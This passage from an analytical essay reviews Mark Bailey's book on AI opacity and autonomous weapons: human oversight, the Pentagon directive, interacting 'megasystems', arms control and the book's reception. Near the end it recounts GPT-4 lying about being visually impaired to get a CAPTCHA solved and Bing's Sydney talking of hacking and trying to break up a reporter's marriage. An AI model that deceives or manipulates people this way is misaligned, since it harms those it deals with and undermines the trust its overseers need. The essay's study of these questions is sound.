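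Neural networks have since learned much of this kind of recognition from examples, without anyone writing it down, but this brings back opacity. Bailey's argument about opacity is strongest here, because the governor's rules may be readable but they depend on the network's output. If the network labels a cemetery as a car park, the rules won't protect it.

Arkin's comparison still stands, because soldiers also misread what they see. Ray Ramos's Ranger platoon fought for 27 hours in the mountains of Afghanistan in 2009. Ramos (2026) admits the error with his title, *We Shot the Wrong People*, but still argues for human judgment. Whether humans or autonomous weapons err less depends on their error rates in real combat, and Arkin's survey covers only humans.

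Bailey's point about restraint would be stronger if it rested on the fact that soldiers sometimes refuse criminal orders. A software governor in the weapon could block such orders too, but whoever controls the weapon can delete the rule. A government that wanted a massacre would then need only a few willing programmers instead of many willing soldiers.

### The political cost of war

In 2023 Bailey added that AI weapons put fewer soldiers in danger, which makes war less politically damaging and so prolongs it. Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, made a related point on the 80,000 Hours podcast in 2025. He said that for wars to end, "politically, people will have to suffer and die".

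Explainability would not solve this problem and might make it worse, because a reliable weapon is easier to send. But the argument objects to keeping soldiers at a distance rather than to letting machines make decisions. If it rules out autonomous weapons, it also counts against cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones, which keep soldiers out of danger too.

### Speed and the human check

Bailey does not think human oversight will last. He told Hunt that militaries adopt AI to act faster, and that having a person at each decision point slows them down. He expects "a race to the bottom", because a military that keeps its checks will fear losing to one that drops them.

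In June 2026, President Trump directed the armed forces and national security agencies to adopt AI faster, as the journalist Stephanie Weaver (2026) reported in *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence*. In December, the Pentagon set near-term deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Vincent (2026) in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

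Militaries also have reasons to keep people in control. Boyd and colleagues agree that people can be a bottleneck, but they explain that human pilots were still flying Ukraine's drones in late 2025 because AI becomes unreliable when the battlefield differs from its training data. Speed also matters much more for some targets than for others. A crew defending a ship against a missile has seconds to respond, while an attack on a building can wait an hour.

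A human check can also fail while it remains formally in place. *From Reliability to Fit* cites research suggesting that human control can get worse as AI improves, because people who only watch a display lose attention and skill and come to trust a system that is usually right. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* raises the same doubt about whether the person can still exercise judgment.

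A large air campaign leaves people little time to check each target. If an armed force wanted to hit 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one team approving them in sequence would have under 90 seconds for each, and ten teams working in parallel would have about 14 minutes. The US-Israeli war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested human approval when a strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

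The cause is still in dispute. Press reports citing US officials attribute it to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir, whose targeting software US forces used in the war, says there is no evidence that the software was at fault.

If the press reports are right, Minab supports Bailey's forecast about oversight but not his explanation of the danger, because an outdated record is easy to explain afterwards. A person who checks a target against the same outdated record will approve it, however long they take. Ignored warnings would be more damaging to the case for human approval, because people would have had the information and not acted on it. None of this shows that haste caused the deaths or that a weapon acting alone would have done better.

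### What the Pentagon requires

Bailey repeated to Hunt a claim he had made in 2023, that the Pentagon requires a human in or on the loop for any AI decision-making. But the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 covers only weapon systems, and its phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" does not mean that someone must watch every weapon. Its definition of autonomous weapons includes, but is not limited to, those with a supervisor who can override them. Senior officials must review most autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding, but they may approve one that nobody supervises. The directive exempts some defensive systems with a human supervisor, such as guns protecting a ship, from that review.

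Bailey's mistake may come from a different document. His note for the claim in the Research Short cites an ethics framework for the intelligence agencies rather than the directive. The correction makes his worry more pressing, because a military may be able to remove the human check without breaking a rule.

The directive's wording may soon change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* described an update as pending in July 2026 and said people routinely confuse the different classes of autonomous weapon. A month earlier, the Senate Armed Services Committee had endorsed a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill became law, Congress would have to agree to any change, but the phrase still wouldn't require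 a person in or on the loop.

### When many systems interact

Bailey's distributed AI problem arises when militaries connect AI systems at every level, from the single weapon to national strategy. Each system adds some uncertainty, and the next one acts on it. If ten systems work in a chain, each is right 99% of the time, and their errors are independent, the whole chain is right only about 90% of the time. Bailey also expects the systems to react to one another, and to people, until the whole network shifts abruptly into a state nobody planned, which he fears more than accumulated error. Scharre's version is a "flash war", in which opposing systems escalate too fast for people to control.

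Schneider's *From LLMs to the Global Brain* (2024) describes the civilian counterpart, in which competing organisations build AI services that have different goals and interact in ways nobody designed. She calls the difficulty of controlling the result the megasystem control problem. She compares testing one chatbot to studying a single bird to explain a flock. She also expects specialists to struggle to tell where one network ends and another begins, which would make it hard to determine whose system caused an accident.

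She offers little evidence that separate commercial services will merge into something with aims of its own. She cites an OpenAI experiment in which two teams of AI agents playing hide-and-seek learned to stockpile objects from their surroundings. The researchers had not taught them this, but had rewarded them for winning, and the objects helped them win. The experiment shows only that competition can produce surprising tactics in a game.

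In the military version, two opposing systems can escalate without any such merger, even when each does exactly what its designers intended. Rival armies also keep their systems secret and try to fool each other's, so nobody can test them together before a war. This danger would remain even if engineers could explain each system separately.

Bailey develops the idea further in a later abstract on PhilPeople, where he argues that AI safety research usually assumes a single, bounded agent with a clear objective, whereas AI megasystems are vast, decentralised networks. This changes the book's argument considerably, because its chain from explainability to alignment to control describes one system at a time, and a megasystem may have no single objective to align. In another abstract, he suggests measuring the degree to which a group of interacting systems cannot be reduced to its parts, which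 might help to show which networks count as megasystems.

### Treaties, chips and deterrence

In March 2023 Bailey wrote that treaties and export controls had slowed the spread of nuclear weapons but could not stop the spread of AI, because anyone with some coding knowledge and enough computing power can use the algorithms. He still wanted international norms that severely restricted lethal autonomous weapons. These positions are compatible, since states can agree not to use a weapon they all know how to make.

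The book keeps the comparison to nuclear weapons. According to McGraw, Bailey warns that there will be no going back once weapons with fully integrated AI exist, and the book ends with proposals for cooperation. Kauffman quotes its call to abandon "our tendency to succumb to the pressures of global competition".

By August 2025 Bailey was more open to a treaty, though not more hopeful. On The Convergence he said that he couldn't just go out and buy uranium, but could rent computers and train a model. He suggested that governments might control certain chips, or data centres above a certain size. Such controls could limit who trains the largest models, including any that help to plan a war. They would do little about drones that recognise vehicles, because a small model on a cheap chip is enough for that task.

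Bailey told Hunt that if the world reaches no consensus, the next best outcome is mutual assured destruction, as in the Cold War. This is hard to reconcile with the rest of his argument. Deterrence works when each side can predict how the other will respond to an attack, and Bailey's complaint about military AI is that nobody can predict what it will do.

Boyd and colleagues draw a mixed lesson from earlier weapons treaties. States banned expanding bullets in 1899, but many colonial powers argued that the ban covered only wars between European nations. A 1925 protocol banned the use of chemical weapons but let countries stockpile them. Only the 1993 convention banned possession and gave inspectors real powers. Autonomy would be harder for inspectors to detect than gas, because a human-piloted drone and an autonomous one may differ only in their software.

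The UN's group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons has been negotiating a draft known as the rolling text. The group works by consensus, so a single state can hold up the negotiations. The Congressional Research Service (2026) noted in March that international forums still had not agreed on a definition of these weapons.

In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement did not cover conventional weapons such as drones. It also did not specify how much control is enough, so a president with a few minutes to judge an AI system's warning of an attack would still formally be in control.

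Writing in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security* in June, before that autumn's summits between the two countries, the historian Niall Ferguson (2026) saw little sign of a wider AI arms control agreement.

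## How the book was received in 2025 and 2026

Bailey doubts that governments will agree on limits unprompted. He told Hunt that he wrote the book for the general public, hoping readers would think about AI for themselves and then tell their leaders their opinions, which he called "the only way" to change minds.

The public response seems to have been small. Two outlets for military readers reviewed the book, Bailey gave interviews to a few podcasts and a television series, and a conference run by his co-author included a discussion of it. Most of the response was friendly. All the responses with a known date are from 2025, before the break-ins by AI models and the strike on the school in Minab, so neither reviewer could compare the book with those events.

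### The reviews and the medal

McGraw's review, dated 9 June 2025 in Air University Press' *Book Reviews*, is the more detailed and critical of the two. McGraw likes the plain examples, especially the one about bees, which he thinks make the book accessible to readers who know nothing about AI. He also praises its range, from computer science to military ethics and the philosophy of human decisions. Most writing on AI weapons deals with policy, law or technical capability, and he values that Bailey asks whether anyone should build them at all. He finds the comparison with nuclear weapons "extremely useful" for conveying how serious the subject is.

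He complains that military personnel and policymakers may find some of the discussions too abstract, and he expects readers with a background in philosophy or AI to gain the most. These criticisms are slightly at odds with the rest of his review, which praises the book as accessible and ends by calling it a "must-read" for people directly involved in the field. Both judgements could be right, because an officer can follow the story of the bees and still not know what to do differently when testing a drone.

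McGraw's other complaint is that the passages on AI consciousness and the unknowability of machine intentions could leave scientifically minded readers "wanting more empirical grounding".

Kauffman's April 2025 review for the Military Writers Society of America (MWSA) mostly describes the book. She thinks the book clearly explains how fully autonomous systems differ from those that a person must approve or can interrupt. She has only one mild reservation, which is that Bailey doesn't list his academic credentials. The "simple message" she finds in the book is that nobody can know how advanced autonomous AI will make decisions, and that it will probably make different decisions than people would.

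The two halves of that message are in some tension, because saying that a machine probably won't decide as a person would is already a prediction about it. Bailey could answer that he knows only that its decisions will differ, not what they will be. Kauffman doesn't raise the problem. McGraw also accepts the weakest step in Bailey's argument, writing that AI is hard to predict because it is hard to understand.

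The society later gave the book a silver medal in its Reference category. Its magazine, Dispatches (2025), lists only one other award in that category, a bronze for Edward Corcoran's *Revive the American Dream*. According to MWSA's *Special Recognition Awards*, three reviewers score each book against a fixed standard rather than against other books, and their average decides the medal. The society awarded 56 medals in 2025, 24 of them gold, to books ranging from thrillers to picture books. Finalists must keep paying their membership dues until the awards banquet. The medal is evidence that three readers thought well of the book, and Kauffman may have been one of them.

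### The book salon and Closer To Truth

Schneider runs MindFest, an annual conference on AI and the mind at Florida Atlantic University. In 2025 it included a "book salon" on *Unknowable Minds*. The university's *MindFest 2025* lists Schneider as moderator and Julia Mossbridge, founder of the Mossbridge Institute, and Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, as panellists.

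Schneider and Bailey have written together on both AI and consciousness, and Bailey belongs to her research centre, the Center for the Future Mind. The centre announced a video of the salon in its newsletter and, in the same issue, welcomed Mossbridge as a new member. Of the three, only Frazier has no evident tie to Bailey or the centre. The centre's written accounts describe the book and name the speakers but mention no disagreement. On Hunt's podcast, Schneider recalled only that the session had gone over well.

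The conference also partnered with Closer To Truth, a television series on science and philosophy hosted by Robert Lawrence Kuhn. Schneider said the partnership "helped amplify the voices" of the keynote speakers. The series released two interviews with Bailey. *Mark Bailey on Unknowable Minds* is about autonomous weapons, and *Mark Bailey on AI* is a 42-minute discussion of consciousness, dangers and morality. The published descriptions include Bailey's job titles but no objections to his thesis.

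Kuhn is another of Bailey's co-authors. Florida Atlantic University's *Spotlight* lists a white paper by Schneider, Kuhn, Bailey and two others on whether AI is conscious. Invitations from co-authors are weak evidence that outsiders were interested in the book, though co-authors can still ask each other hard questions.

### What the podcast hosts asked

Hunt was a keynote speaker at the same conference, where Bailey gave him a copy of the book. Hunt said he had read all of it and found it "quite well done". He thought any lay reader could follow it, but that it also had ideas specialists would need. Schneider, the other guest, added that her students loved it. After Bailey summarized his argument, Hunt called it "really important stuff".

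Hunt did disagree with Bailey on two points, neither of which affects the book's main claim. He thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that rivals can cooperate, while Bailey was more pessimistic. He also questioned Bailey's idea that AI might be the Great Filter. If artificial minds had replaced living civilizations elsewhere, Hunt said, people should see a galaxy full of them.

Schneider came closer to disagreeing with the book, although she and Bailey spoke as allies. Bailey attributes the control problem to opacity. Schneider said that people can still turn AI systems off, but might lose this ability because companies and states fail to coordinate, as they have over global warming. If she is right, a system that everyone understood could still be dangerous if its owners refused to switch it off for fear of their rivals, while an opaque system might be fairly safe if they all agreed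 to switch it off. This is a serious alternative to Bailey's account, but Hunt had only five minutes left, and Bailey was happy to move on.

The US Army's "Mad Scientist" podcast, The Convergence, interviewed Bailey on 8 August 2025 and released the episode on 28 August. The hosts largely agreed with him. One added, as an example, that chatbots had often given his team sources that did not exist.

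The same host then came closer than any other interviewer to seriously challenging Bailey. He had planned to ask whether the United States should decide differently if a rival had fully autonomous weapons and "definitive overmatch", meaning clear military superiority. But he thought Bailey had already dealt with this, so he asked which groups were working on treaties and policy instead.

Bailey had said that competition might push countries into using autonomous weapons and that he didn't want this to happen, but he had not really addressed whether the United States should hold back alone. His objections point to different answers. If a machine's decision to kill violates human dignity, it does so whatever weapons the other side has. But if the problem is that the machine is unpredictable, a country facing defeat might reasonably accept the risk. An answer would have been more useful to an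 Army audience than almost anything else in the interview.

Bailey also appeared on a podcast hosted by the author Jeffrey James Higgins. Inkandescent's announcement, *Today at Elaine’s Literary Salon*, repeats the book's synopsis almost word for word and presents parts of it as quotations from Bailey. In the synopsis, an intelligence "awakens" in a secret military facility and devises strategies that defy human ethics and the laws of war. McGraw wanted evidence for this kind of claim.

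### Whether the book needed more evidence

McGraw's objection is fair where it concerns machine intentions. Bailey's 2023 papers are inconsistent about whether AI systems have intentions, so a reader can reasonably ask what would count as a sign of one.

The question of consciousness is harder, because nobody could have given McGraw the evidence he wanted. Schneider explains part of the difficulty in *Which AI’s Might be Conscious, and Why it Matters*, a guest post on a philosophy website. Chatbots have learned from a vast amount of human writing about minds and feelings, so they will produce claims of being conscious whether or not they are. A comment under the post, signed as an instance of the model Claude Sonnet 4.5, put the chance that the instance was conscious at about 58%, but on Schneider's account that figure is almost no evidence either way.

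Schneider has proposed a test for AI consciousness, but she told Hunt that it works on language models only if they have had no access to what people know about consciousness and the brain. Today's chatbots have been trained on that material. She wants a set of different tests, including a new measure called Spectral Phi, and names Bailey as its primary author. Bailey has therefore been working on the kind of evidence that McGraw found lacking in the book.

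Machine consciousness also matters more to the argument about weapons than McGraw's review suggests. Bailey's appeal to dignity assumes that a machine cannot appreciate a person's humanity. Someone who thinks a machine might be conscious has reason to doubt this, and Bailey cannot yet point to a test that would settle it.

McGraw asks for evidence about consciousness and intentions. He could also have asked for evidence about unpredictability, since the case against autonomous weapons depends much more on it. He mentions the book's case studies, but his only example of an AI acting unpredictably is the fictional Titan Mind.

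Real examples were available. Schneider tells the story of GPT-4 hiring a person to solve a CAPTCHA, one of the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, and telling the person that it was visually impaired. Her source is a 2023 article that she wrote with Bailey. She also recalls the early version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that called itself Sydney, which in February 2023 said it wanted to hack into computers and tried to break up a reporter's marriage.

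Evidence like this would have made the book more convincing, but Bailey might also have had to claim less. Schneider notes that such outbursts became rarer after the companies used human feedback to adjust their models. Engineers could evidently make a system more predictable without being able to read its parameters. She still worries that the erratic behaviour could return as models grow or interact with one another, but this is a weaker claim than saying their behaviour is unknowable.

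Bailey's boldest claim is that people will never understand how AI reaches its decisions. More data would not have helped, because no number of failures, however strange, could show that it is true.

### Scholarly attention

The book appears to have had very little scholarly response. Reviews in philosophy or intelligence journals are hard to find, as are academic works that cite it, though a few may exist. McGraw's review, which accompanies Air University Press's *Air and Space Power Journal*, is the closest to a review in a scholarly journal. Schneider's paper on the global brain thanks Bailey for helpful conversations, but it isn't a response to the book, because she finished it on 19 January 2025, about two weeks before the book came out.

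Philosophers were paying attention to superpsychism, a theory Bailey proposed with Schneider that places consciousness at the most basic level of reality and connects it with quantum entanglement. Hunt mentioned that the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* was preparing a special issue on their paper, with replies. *Unknowable Minds* does not seem to have prompted a similar exchange, perhaps because Bailey wrote it for beginners and had already published several of its main ideas.

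Military writers and the people around Schneider's centre took up the book. Specialists in the ethics and law of war apparently did not, and neither did interpretability researchers, who study the inside of neural networks. These two groups would have been its most useful critics. An interpretability researcher could have questioned Bailey's doubt that explainability is solvable, and someone who shares Arkin's hopes for military robots could have asked how often soldiers make the same mistakes as machines. Without them, the most pointed published reply to Bailey is still Downes's parody of the 2023 essay.
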